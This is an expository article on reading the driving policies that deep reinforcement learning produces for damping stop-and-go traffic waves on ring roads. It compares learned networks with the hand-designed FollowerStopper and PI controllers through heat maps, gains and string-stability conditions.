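# Extracting simple, human-readable rules from driving policies learned by deep reinforcement learning

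## Background: learned driving policies and what it means to read one

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. Researchers use it to produce driving policies. A policy is a function that takes what a vehicle observes, such as its own speed and the distance to the car ahead, and returns an action, such as an acceleration. Traffic engineers call this a "controller" or "control law". Some learned policies drive a single car so well that the cars behind it stop bunching into jams. But a trained network is a list of numbers, often several thousand, and nobody can tell from reading them how the car will behave or why. Researchers have therefore tried to restate such policies in readable form, for instance as a target speed, a short program or a small decision tree.

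### How the training works

Saulières (2026) defines the basic terms in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in a given state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a single number. The policy determines which action the agent takes in each state, and the agent is trained to maximize its total reward. If the agent can access only part of the state, that part is called its observation.

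In a simple case from *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022), a neural network controls one of 22 simulated cars on a single-lane ring road. The observation consists of this automated vehicle's (AV's) speed, its distance to the car in front and that car's speed. The action is an acceleration, which the network chooses every tenth of a second, within fixed limits for braking and speeding up. The reward is the average speed of all 22 cars. The open-source traffic simulator, SUMO, also has a failsafe that overrides the policy in most situations that would end in a crash, so the AV's observed behavior depends on both the network and the failsafe.

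At the start the network's weights are arbitrary and the car drives badly. A policy-gradient update improves them a little. The computer runs the simulation several dozen times with the weights fixed and records every observation, action and reward. During training the network outputs probabilities for actions, so the car tries slightly different accelerations in similar situations. For each action the computer adds up the rewards that followed it, giving later rewards less weight. It then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that this action becomes more probable after this observation, and nudges it in proportion to the sum. Yan and colleagues first subtract the running average from the rewards, so that actions followed by worse traffic than usual tend to become less probable. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, the update is

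$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action $a_t$ in the state $s_t$, $r_{t'}$ is the reward at the later time $t'$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$, slightly below one, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and ten steps a second, a reward that arrives 100 seconds after an action still counts for 37 per cent of its value. The training can therefore credit a car for braking gently now and sparing the cars behind it a jam a minute later.

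Yan and colleagues used a variant, Trust Region Policy Optimization, which limits how much the probabilities can change in one update. Training used up to 200 updates, each based on 40 to 45 simulated runs. On the ring, a run lasts 1,000 simulated seconds, so a full training involves roughly 80 or 90 million decisions. This took less than three hours on a 48-core machine. The update formula contains no traffic theory, no examples of good driving, and nothing that favours weights a person could understand.

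### Waves without an obstacle

The standard test for such policies is the stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or standing cars that travels backwards through traffic although nothing blocks the road. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment that produced one. They spaced 22 cars evenly around a 230 m circular track and asked the drivers to keep to 30 km/h. According to a Plus news item, *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* (2008), traffic flowed smoothly at first, then a wave developed that brought some cars almost to a halt while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. After five minutes the jam was stable and moved backwards at about 20 km/h. Jams on real highways also move at this speed, according to *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles* (Sugiyama, 2014).

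The jam moves backwards because cars leave it at the front and join it at the rear. No car stays in it for long, and no driver causes it in any ordinary sense. Whether a jam forms depends heavily on the density of cars. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the experiment in an indoor baseball stadium, on a 314 m ring with between 10 and 40 cars. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars, and jams appeared with 28 or more. The threshold at these low speeds was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, below the density of about 96 on Sugiyama's original ring. The drivers' temperament also matters. On the first day of the stadium experiment the drivers were extremely cautious and the fluctuations in speed did not grow with density, and the researchers based most of their analysis on the second day.

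A ring has no junctions, lane changes or hills, and no traffic enters or leaves it, so any disruption to the flow must come from the way drivers follow one another. After seventy years of study, researchers still only partly understand how a small disturbance turns into a self-sustaining wave, according to *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025).

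### The Intelligent Driver Model and the uniform-flow speed

Training needs millions of simulated seconds, and the simulator needs a stand-in for the human drivers. Most of the work discussed here uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out as a formula for a driver's acceleration:

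$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) used the values in the table below for their ring-road simulations in *Flow*. Flow is their open-source software for training driving policies in SUMO.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\dot v$ | the driver's acceleration | computed |
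| $v$ | the driver's own speed | varies |
| $s$ | gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | varies |
| $\Delta v$ | own speed minus the leader's speed | varies |
| $s^*$ | the gap the driver wants at this moment | computed |
| $v_0$ | desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| $s_0$ | minimum spacing, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| $T$ | time gap to the car ahead | 1 s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
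| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | exponent for how acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 |

The first two terms in the bracket describe a driver on an empty road, who accelerates at $a$ from rest and eases off on approaching $v_0$. The last term slows the driver. It grows when the actual gap falls short of the desired gap, which widens when the driver is closing in on the car ahead. For example, a driver travelling at 4.82 m/s with a gap of 6.82 m to a leader at the same speed holds steady, because the terms cancel. If the leader is 1 m/s slower, the desired gap rises to about 8.8 m and the driver brakes at roughly 0.7 m/s².

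Those two figures are the equilibrium for 22 cars on a ring of 260 m. Suppose that all cars travel at one speed with equal gaps. Each car then has $260/22 = 11.82$ m of road to itself. This is the headway, the distance from one point on a car to the same point on the next. Subtracting 5 m for the car leaves a gap of 6.82 m. Nobody accelerates and nobody approaches anybody, so $\dot v = 0$ and $\Delta v = 0$, and the formula reduces to

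$$s = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}$$

At such low speeds the square root differs from one by less than a thousandth. Dropping it gives $v \approx (s - s_0)/T = (6.82 - 2)/1 = 4.82$ m/s, a little over 17 km/h, which is the uniform-flow speed that Wu and colleagues report for this ring. On a 230 m ring, the same steps give a gap of 5.45 m and a speed of 3.45 m/s, which also matches their figure. Sugiyama's drivers started at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, on a ring of that length, so the model with these values represents drivers who keep much more distance than Sugiyama's did.

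The uniform-flow speed is the benchmark for a single automated car on a ring. Each extra metre that the automated car leaves in front of itself reduces the combined gaps of the other 21 cars by a metre and lowers the speed they can sustain by about 0.05 m/s. Wu and colleagues treat the uniform-flow speed as a close approximation to the best attainable average speed, not an exact upper limit, and several automated cars can exceed it by following one another more closely than the IDM would.

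Without intervention, simulated drivers do not stay at this speed. Uniform flow is an unstable equilibrium, so the slightest disturbance ends it. The wave is stable, and traffic that departs from it slightly returns to it. To help, an automated car has to keep traffic close to uniform flow even though the other drivers keep departing from it.

### Why a few automated cars can be enough

Wu and colleagues use the term mixed autonomy for traffic that combines automated and human-driven vehicles in any proportion. Even one automated car in 22, a share of 4.5 per cent, matters on a single lane, because nobody can overtake and whatever the automated car does affects every driver behind it.

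The effect can be put in numbers. Let a car's speed waver slightly. The driver behind reproduces the wavering, somewhat larger or smaller, and hands it on to the next. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, describe each driver by three sensitivities: $\alpha_1$ to the gap, $\alpha_2$ to the driver's own speed and $\alpha_3$ to the leader's speed. A driver avoids amplifying small disturbances of any frequency only if

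$$\alpha_2^2 - \alpha_3^2 \ge 2\alpha_1$$

For the IDM at 4.82 m/s, the sensitivities are about 0.29, 0.87 and 0.58. The left side is then 0.43 and the right side 0.59, so the condition fails. Each car amplifies a disturbance by at most about 3 per cent, when the disturbance repeats about every 24 seconds. But these factors multiply from car to car, so 21 such drivers in a row nearly double the disturbance by the time it has gone round the ring. If the one automated car halves it, the growth stops for every car.

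Traffic is string stable when small disturbances do not grow in it. In theory, with no noise and no limit on how strongly it can react, a single automated car can make any number of human drivers string stable. Real engines, brakes and sensors have limits, and Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) show in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* that these limit how many drivers one automated car can stabilize. Using fewer automated cars also makes traffic less robust. In one of their simulations, traffic stayed string stable when the share of automated cars fell by 62 per cent, but the cars deviated 28 per cent more from even spacing and the margin against errors in the model shrank by 92 per cent.

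This algebra holds only for small disturbances near uniform flow. For a fully grown wave, in which cars stand still, the argument has to come from simulation or from real cars. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) make the practical argument in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. Drivers in a wave alternate between going faster and slower than average. A car that drives at the average speed covers the same distance in the same time with less accelerating and braking, and the driver behind it has less to react to. They tested this with 21 or 22 real cars on a 260 m ring, one of them under a hand-designed controller called FollowerStopper, and the waves died down. They told the other drivers to emphasize catching up whenever a gap opened, so that none of them would smooth the traffic on their own.

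In *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Wang and Li (2018) proved that mixed traffic on a ring is stabilisable but not completely controllable. The automated cars can make the whole ring settle, but they cannot bring the other cars into every possible arrangement of positions and speeds. In their numerical examples, automating 5 per cent of the cars raised the traffic speed by over 6 per cent.

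### Reading a time-space diagram

Much of what researchers know about learned driving policies comes from looking at plots, above all time-space diagrams, which show the position of every vehicle over time. Time usually runs to the right and position along the road runs upwards, so each moving car appears as a rising line. A steeper line means a faster car, and a level stretch means the car is standing still. The vertical distance between two neighbouring lines is the headway. On a ring road, a line that reaches the top edge starts again at the bottom, since the end of the track is also its beginning.

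Uniform flow appears as parallel, evenly spaced straight lines. In a stop-and-go wave, each line has a flat step, which comes slightly later and lower for each following car. Together the steps form a band that slopes downwards across the rising lines, and the slope of the band is the speed of the wave. A wave moving at 20 km/h takes about 41 seconds to go once round a 230 m ring. Some authors, including Tadaki and colleagues, swap the axes and plot time upwards, so stopped cars appear as vertical lines.

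Yan and colleagues let the simulated human drivers control every car until time zero, then switch the network on. The automated car's line is in bold. On the single ring, the sloping bands fade and the lines straighten soon afterwards. Yan and colleagues used diagrams like this one, along with videos, to write their derived policies, which are short rules that reproduce the behaviour they had seen. The diagram shows that the bold line became straight, but it doesn't show the three numbers that the network received at each step or how much each one affected its output.

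### Readability, fidelity and performance

A rule that restates a learned policy can be judged on its readability, fidelity and performance. It is readable if a person can see from the rule itself why a given observation leads to a given action. Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable when its form alone allows this, as with an equation or a set of rules. Fidelity is how closely the rule's actions agree with those of the original network when both receive the same observations. This is the property wanted in a surrogate, Saulières' term for a second, understandable policy that imitates an opaque one. Performance is the score on the task itself, such as average speed on a ring or vehicles per hour through a bottleneck, and can be measured without the network.

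A rule can be readable, match the network closely, or drive well without doing all three. "Hold one steady speed" is easy to read and may do well on a ring road, even if the network brakes and accelerates. A decision tree with ten thousand leaves might copy the network almost perfectly but be no easier to understand. A copy that differs from the network in one action out of a thousand may still crash if the network would have braked at that moment.

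## One car on a ring road: a hand-designed controller and a learned one compared

One way to read a driving policy is to draw its response map, which gives the action for every combination of inputs. If a car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, the map assigns an acceleration to each combination of the three. Fixing one input, varying the other two over a grid and colouring each cell by the acceleration produces a heat map. A dozen heat maps, each with a different value of the fixed input, cover the policy well.

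Each additional input multiplies the number of pictures needed, so nobody can draw the full map of a policy with many inputs. The policy must also be memoryless, because the present readings don't determine the acceleration if it depends on what the car did half a minute ago. The single automated car on a ring road suits the method because researchers have trained a memoryless network with three inputs for it, and engineers had already designed controllers for the same job.

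### FollowerStopper

Stern and colleagues ran their ring experiments with the University of Arizona's CAT Vehicle, a car whose speed a computer could control while a person steered. The car measured the gap to the car ahead thirty times a second. The controller used the gap, its rate of change and the car's own speed to compute a commanded speed, and a lower-level controller turned that speed into pressure on the accelerator or the brake.

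FollowerStopper holds a desired speed $U$, which a person supplies, whenever the gap is large enough. At smaller gaps it commands something slower. With $s$ for the gap, the rule is

$$v^{\text{cmd}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le s_1 \\[2pt] v\,\dfrac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1} & s_1 < s \le s_2 \\[6pt] v+(U-v)\,\dfrac{s-s_2}{s_3-s_2} & s_2 < s \le s_3 \\[6pt] U & s > s_3 \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the leader's speed or $U$, whichever is lower. Beyond $s_3$ the leader has no influence at all, and the car behaves as if on ordinary cruise control. As the gap shrinks from $s_3$ to $s_2$, the command slides from $U$ to the leader's speed. From $s_2$ to $s_1$ it slides on to zero, and below $s_1$ the car must stop. The pieces join without a jump.

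The three boundaries move with the closing speed $c$, which is the car's own speed minus the leader's, or zero if the leader is pulling away:

$$s_k = s_k^0 + \frac{c^2}{2d_k}$$

A car that closes at speed $c$ and brakes at the constant rate $d$ uses up $c^2/2d$ of the gap before it stops closing. Each boundary is therefore a fixed reserve plus a braking distance. Stern and colleagues chose these values:

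| Boundary | Reserve $s_k^0$ | Braking rate $d_k$ | Boundary when closing at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 4.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 7.5 m |
| $s_2$ | 5.25 m | 1.0 m/s² | 9.75 m |
| $s_3$ | 6.0 m | 0.5 m/s² | 15 m |

Suppose that $U$ is 7.5 m/s, the car is travelling at that speed, and the leader is 12 m ahead at 4.5 m/s. The closing speed is 3 m/s, so the last column applies, and 12 m lies between $s_2$ and $s_3$. The command is

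$$4.5 + (7.5-4.5)\times\frac{12-9.75}{15-9.75} \approx 5.8 \text{ m/s}$$

At a gap of 16 m the command would still be 7.5 m/s, at 8.5 m it would be 2 m/s, and at 7 m it would be zero. As soon as the car slows, the closing speed falls and the boundaries move closer to the leader, so the command rises again. The car therefore slows gradually instead of dropping to 5.8 m/s at once. If the leader were also travelling at 7.5 m/s, a gap of 12 m would require no change in speed.

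FollowerStopper is a response map that its designers drew before building the controller. They published it as a diagram of gap against speed difference, which three parabolas divide into regions.

### PI with saturation

FollowerStopper needs someone outside the car to supply $U$. The other controller in the experiment estimates it. "PI" stands for proportional-integral, a standard industrial scheme that corrects both the present error and its accumulated past. "Saturation" means that the correction stops growing beyond set limits. The car averages its own speed over the last 38 seconds, roughly one lap of the ring, and takes that average as $U$. The target speed is

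$$v^{\text{target}} = U + 1\text{ m/s} \times \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{s-7}{30-7},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

with the gap in metres. At gaps up to 7 m the target equals the average. Above that it rises, by at most 1 m/s, so that the car eventually catches up. At 12 m the addition is about 0.2 m/s.

The controller then mixes the target with the leader's speed to set the command. When the safety distance is at its minimum of 4 m, the car copies the leader's speed at gaps below 4 m. At gaps above 6 m, the controller leaves out the leader's speed and sets each new command halfway between the target and the previous command. Between 4 and 6 m, it blends these two rules. The controller has memory because it uses a 38-second average and its own previous command, so a map over gap and speeds can show its behavior for only one assumed history at a time.

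### What the field experiment found

In the FollowerStopper run, with 21 cars, the researchers let a wave form, switched the controller on and then raised $U$ in steps.

| Phase | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Throughput (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, human driver | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| $U$ = 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
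| $U$ = 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| $U$ = 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| $U$ = 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| $U$ = 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Human driver again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At 7.5 m/s, the best setting, the 21 cars together used 42.5 per cent less fuel than in the wave. At 8.0 m/s the automated car was faster than the traffic, so it caught up with the car ahead and had to slow down, and the wave returned.

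The headline fuel saving compares the wave with the best phase. When the researchers returned to 7.5 m/s after the failure, fuel use was 32 per cent below the wave's level, which is still a large saving. The 14 per cent throughput gain is harder to attribute to the controller, because throughput was highest in the last phase, after the human driver took over again. All the phases came from a single run, and each lasted between 47 and 104 seconds.

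PI with saturation, tested with 22 cars, cut fuel use by 28.1 per cent and throughput by 2.5 per cent. It removed the wave, but a second one formed while the controller was running and then died down. In a third run, a trained driver was told only to average 14 miles per hour, later 16, unless safety required a lower speed. This cut fuel use by 22.1 per cent. The instruction is close to the constant-speed rule that Yan and colleagues later wrote down after watching a trained network.

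### A network with 28 numbers

Wu and colleagues cite the field experiment as their motivation for studying the same problem in simulation with their Flow software. In the third version of their preprint, the learned controller receives what the car's own sensors could measure: its speed, the leader's speed minus its own, and the headway. The software divides the speeds by 30 m/s and the headway by 270 m to put them on a similar scale. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and squashes the result with the hyperbolic tangent function. The network outputs an acceleration.

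The network has only 28 parameters. Each of its two hidden layers has 12, made up of $3\times3$ weights and 3 biases, and the output layer has 3 weights and 1 bias.

The reward at each step is the mean speed of all 22 cars minus 0.1 times the absolute acceleration of the automated car:

$$r = \frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} v_i - 0.1\,|a|$$

An acceleration of 1 m/s² thus reduces the reward as much as a drop of 0.1 m/s in every car's speed. The formula rewards smooth driving but contains no target speed or preferred gap.

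Training took six million steps, the equivalent of 2,000 runs of 300 seconds, and six hours on three laptop processors. Wu and colleagues varied the track length from run to run, up to 270 m (the minimum is 230 m in their text but 220 m in a table), then tested the trained controller on tracks from 210 to 290 m. With 22 cars, the uniform-flow speed ranges from about 2.5 m/s on the shortest test track to 6.2 m/s on the longest, so no single speed suits them all.

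The network brought traffic very close to the uniform-flow speed on every track length, including those outside the training range. A second learned controller, a recurrent network with five memory units, did about as well and settled the traffic faster. Memory was therefore unnecessary for a near-optimal average speed, so a map over three inputs can completely describe a good controller.

The hand-designed controllers removed the waves only at or below the traffic density they had been calibrated for. On the 260 m track, Wu and colleagues set FollowerStopper to 4.15 m/s, the highest fixed setting that still suppressed the waves there. Traffic stabilized at that speed, below the uniform-flow speed of 4.82 m/s. PI with saturation, using the parameters from the field experiment, performed reasonably well at 260 m, but on shorter tracks it did only slightly better than traffic with no automated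 car.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the network trained on a range of tracks, while FollowerStopper used one value tuned for a single track. Wu and colleagues left more careful tuning outside the scope of their work. However, *The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022) also found an advantage for reinforcement learning in a broader comparison of ten published algorithms. Across more than 3,000 simulations, with anywhere from one automated car to a full ring of them, the reinforcement learning controller gave the most consistent improvement. Those simulations also ran in Flow, so they share its assumptions about human drivers.

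### Why the formulas depend on calibration

Wu and colleagues noted that FollowerStopper often failed at settings well below the uniform-flow speed. The formulas suggest that this happens because a higher setting leaves the automated car less room to absorb a wave. On the 260 m track, the cars take up 110 m, which leaves 150 m for gaps. At a steady 4.15 m/s, each of the 21 simulated drivers keeps a gap of 6.15 m, so about 21 m remains in front of the automated car. At 4.5 m/s, only 13.5 m remains. If the leader then slows by 3 m/s, the boundary $s_3$ moves out to 15 m, so the automated car drops below $U$ and part of the disturbance passes to the cars behind.

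4.15 m/s is too fast for a 230 m track, where the uniform-flow speed is 3.45 m/s. On a 290 m track the waves disappear, but no car can go faster than the automated car for long, so traffic stays at 4.15 m/s even though 6.2 m/s would be possible.

PI with saturation adjusts its target speed, but its gap thresholds are fixed. On the 260 m track the uniform gap is 6.8 m, just above the range in which the controller blends in the leader's speed. On the 230 m track the uniform gap is 5.45 m, and the leader's speed gets a weight of about a quarter. At 210 m the gap is 4.5 m and the weight is nearly three quarters. A car that copies the speed of a leader in a wave reproduces the wave. This probably accounts for much of the decline, although nobody has tested it by changing only the thresholds.

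A recent simulation supports the arithmetic for FollowerStopper. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (McClain and Bhadani, 2025) simulates ten cars on a 100 m ring with a uniform-flow speed of 5 m/s. Without control, the traffic departed from uniform flow and settled into repeating stop-and-go waves. When FollowerStopper controlled one car, set to 4.75 m/s, the traffic returned to steady flow, and that car kept more than the average spacing of 10 m. FollowerStopper also restored steady flow when the simulated drivers reacted half a second late, even though this delay made the waves appear much sooner in uncontrolled traffic.

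By the same reasoning, FollowerStopper should leave a large opening on Flow's 260 m track once traffic has settled. But Wu and colleagues report that both hand-designed controllers left much smaller openings than the learned ones, and the small network left the largest. So the openings in their time-space diagrams may have formed while the waves were dying down.

### Reading the heat map

Wu and colleagues also plotted the network's response as a heat map, which shows that the network accelerates when the leader is faster and brakes when the leader is slower, so it tends to match the leader's speed. It also accelerates when it has fallen far behind. At a headway of 12 m and a speed near 4.2 m/s, it neither accelerates nor brakes.

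The network may not have learned a target speed, even though its 4.2 m/s is almost exactly FollowerStopper's 4.15 m/s. A headway of 12 m leaves a gap of 7 m, and the uniform-flow formula gives the simulated drivers a speed of $7-2=5.0$ m/s at that gap. The network therefore appears at first to be 0.8 m/s too slow.

But the automated car does not have to keep the same headway as the others. At 4.2 m/s, a simulated driver keeps a headway of 11.2 m. If the leader also travels at 4.2 m/s, the network neither accelerates nor brakes at a headway of 12 m, only 0.8 m more. A ring on which all 22 cars could hold these headways at 4.2 m/s would be $21\times11.2+12\approx247$ m long. The uniform-flow speed for 22 cars on that ring is 4.24 m/s. The automated car's longer headway therefore slows the traffic by about 0.04 m/s, or one per cent, so the heat map is consistent with the near-optimal average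 speeds.

The same check shows that the network's neutral speed must rise with the headway. If it were 4.2 m/s at every headway, the network would hold traffic to that speed on the 260 m track, but it came close to 4.82 m/s there. This is the main structural difference from FollowerStopper, whose neutral speed is $U$ at every gap above 6 m. On a ring, the headway is a rough measure of how crowded the road is, so a car whose speed depends on it adjusts to tracks of different lengths without anyone entering a target speed.

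This reading rests on colours judged by eye, and average speed is a weak check on it. An extra metre of headway for the automated car barely slows the traffic, so quite different neutral headways would produce nearly the same average speed.

### From slopes to gains

A heat map also contains slopes, that is, how much the acceleration changes when one input changes a little. Near a steady state these slopes turn any smooth policy into a linear controller. Writing $\delta$ for small departures from the steady state, and $v_\ell$ for the leader's speed,

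$$\delta \dot v \approx \alpha_1\,\delta s - \alpha_2\,\delta v + \alpha_3\,\delta v_\ell$$

The coefficients are the controller's gains, the same three sensitivities that Bahavarnia and Taha use for human drivers. If the acceleration rises by 0.1 m/s² between the cell for 12 m and the cell for 13 m, with both speeds unchanged, then $\alpha_1$ is about 0.1.

For the small network nobody needs to estimate them from colours. With $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the weights of the hidden layers, $w_3$ for the output weights, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the outputs of the hidden units, the chain rule gives the slopes with respect to the three scaled inputs:

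$$w_3^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(1-z_2^2)\;W_2\;\mathrm{diag}(1-z_1^2)\;W_1$$

Dividing by 30, 30 and 270 undoes the scaling. The slope for headway is then $\alpha_1$, and the slope for the speed difference is $\alpha_3$. The speed difference already includes the car's own speed with a minus sign, so $\alpha_2$ is $\alpha_3$ minus the slope for own speed.

String stability requires $\alpha_2^2-\alpha_3^2\ge2\alpha_1$. The condition becomes easier to read with one more quantity, $\tau=(\alpha_2-\alpha_3)/\alpha_1$. This is the extra gap, in metres, that the car keeps for each extra metre per second of steady speed. Since $\alpha_2^2-\alpha_3^2$ equals $(\alpha_2-\alpha_3)(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)$, the condition is the same as

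$$\alpha_2+\alpha_3 \ge \frac{2}{\tau}$$

The less time a car leaves between itself and the car ahead, the more strongly it must react to speeds to be string stable. The simulated human drivers at 4.82 m/s have a $\tau$ of about 1 second, so their two speed gains would have to add up to 2, but they add up to 1.45. With the same gains, these drivers would become string stable if $\tau$ rose to about 1.4 seconds.

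On the ring, merely not amplifying disturbances may be too little for the automated car, because 21 drivers in a row nearly double a small disturbance. How much of it a car passes on depends on how fast the leader's speed wavers. For an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ the fraction is

$$|G(\omega)| = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_3^2\omega^2}{(\alpha_1-\omega^2)^2+\alpha_2^2\omega^2}}$$

A car with gains of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1 passes on 36 per cent of an oscillation that repeats every 24 seconds, the one that the simulated drivers amplify most. This reduction more than cancels the amplification from those drivers. But the car's $\tau$ is 10 seconds, so its steady speed rises by only 0.1 m/s for each extra metre of gap, and it adapts poorly to a longer or shorter track.

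FollowerStopper is the extreme case because, beyond $s_3$, its command depends on neither the gap nor the leader. This makes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$ zero, so no disturbance passes through, but it also means the controller doesn't return the car to a particular gap. This is harmless on a ring, where the leader eventually comes round again. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that on a straight road, a car that travels more slowly than its leader falls behind and is no longer following anyone.

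### A simple controller that needed a failsafe

Wu and colleagues also trained a linear controller, which seems the easiest of all to read. It has three weights and a constant, and its response map is a tilted plane, so the weights give its gains directly in every state. But it relied on the simulator's failsafes, and without them it crashed or did much worse.

The formula for the simulated human driver helps explain why one set of slopes may not be enough. At 4.82 m/s, with a gap of 6.82 m to a leader at the same speed, the driver has a gap gain of about 0.29. If the gap suddenly shrank to 2 m, a linear controller with that gain would brake at 1.4 m/s². The full formula gives more than 10 m/s², because its braking term grows with the inverse square of the gap. A linear controller with gains strong enough for emergencies would overreact to every small change, while one with gentle gains needs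 something else to prevent the crash.

In Flow, the failsafe could also determine the car's motion. The four numbers describe the controller correctly, but predictions based on them alone would be wrong at the moments that matter most. FollowerStopper avoids this problem, at least in principle, because its formula includes the stopping region. For a learned controller, the sensible precaution is to map what the car does after the failsafe has acted, mark the cells where the failsafe intervened, and run the controller again with the failsafe off, because a short rule that passes only with the failsafe on doesn't fully describe the driving.

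### Stability analyses of later controllers

For several years researchers mostly tested the stability of learned controllers by simulation. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy with four inputs: own speed, own acceleration, speed difference and gap. Its two hidden layers of 32 units contain about 1,250 weights and biases. The reward favours a gap of 2 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel, which indicates where the neutral speeds should lie but does not fix the slopes around them. To test string stability, they simulated five followers behind an artificial leader and a real one. The disturbances shrank, and they call the model unconditionally string stable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five cars, because a disturbance that grows by 3 per cent at each car grows by only 16 per cent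 over five cars but by 86 per cent over 21.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, used the slopes in training. They asked a large language model how a driver would accelerate in many situations and trained a small network on the answers. The network's inputs are speed, spacing and relative speed, so backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in training, also gives the three slopes. They used these slopes to add a penalty to the training objective for violating the stability conditions. Their string stability condition is the one above in different symbols, with relative speed defined as own speed minus the leader's.

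They also give a simpler requirement for the whole map: acceleration should rise with spacing, fall with the car's own speed, and fall as the car closes in on its leader. A person can check this by eye on a heat map. Meeting the requirement guarantees that a single car returns to its steady state behind a steady leader, but not string stability, since the simulated human drivers meet it and still produce waves.

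A conclusion drawn from a controller's slopes holds for only one steady state. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) applied a slope-based test to many simulated mixtures of automated and human-driven vehicles. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the samples amplified disturbances at 10 m/s, but only 14 to 24 per cent did at 30 m/s. At 20 and 30 m/s, the share that amplified disturbances was higher for automated followers. A heat map at one speed is therefore weak evidence of how a policy behaves in all traffic. Wu and colleagues tested their network only on tracks where the uniform-flow speed is about 6 m/s or less.

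Switching between modes complicates the slopes further. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) treats cruise control and car-following as two modes of one formula. In the cruising mode, the vehicle does not respond to the car ahead, as with FollowerStopper beyond $s_3$. Where the modes blend, the spacing and speed gains each include an extra term that depends on how much the two modes' outputs differ. This term cannot be found by examining each mode's gains separately.

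One can also guarantee stability without reading the map. In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (2026), a neural network only adds a correction to a conventional controller, and the network's design limits how strongly its output can respond to its input. If that limit multiplied by the corresponding figure for the conventionally controlled vehicle is less than one, the feedback between the two cannot amplify disturbances without limit. The guarantee covers more than one operating point, but a person learns from it only that the correction is bounded.

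The slopes are easiest to interpret when the policy is already a formula. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) describes a law that AI agents found in recorded driving data. One term restores the steady spacing, another responds to relative speed, and the stability condition can be traced to these two terms. In simulation, a disturbance faded in one configuration but persisted and travelled upstream in another.

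Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, trained a policy on speed, relative speed, gap and a chosen time gap, and judged it by the traffic it produced rather than by examining how it worked. Replacing all human drivers with it raised road capacity by about 7.5 per cent. Compared with the IDM, it improved fuel efficiency by 29 per cent above 50 km/h and by 2 per cent below that speed. The policy would be a good candidate for a full response map because it has only four inputs, one of them fixed for each car.

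### Dozens of inputs

Mapping a controller's full response quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. In Flow's later ring experiments, one network controls from three to eleven cars and receives the position and speed of all 22 cars, which makes 44 inputs. Even if each input had only two values, high and low, a full response map would have $2^{44}$ cells, about 18 trillion. The network has hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units and, when it controls three cars, 10,903 weights and biases.

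A heat map could still show two of the inputs if the other 42 were fixed, but it would depend on the values chosen for them. Many of its cells would also represent arrangements that never occur in traffic, such as two cars in the same place. The network was not trained on those arrangements, and its output for them is irrelevant to how it drives. The slopes are still easy to compute, but each automated car now has 44 of them, and they change with the traffic.

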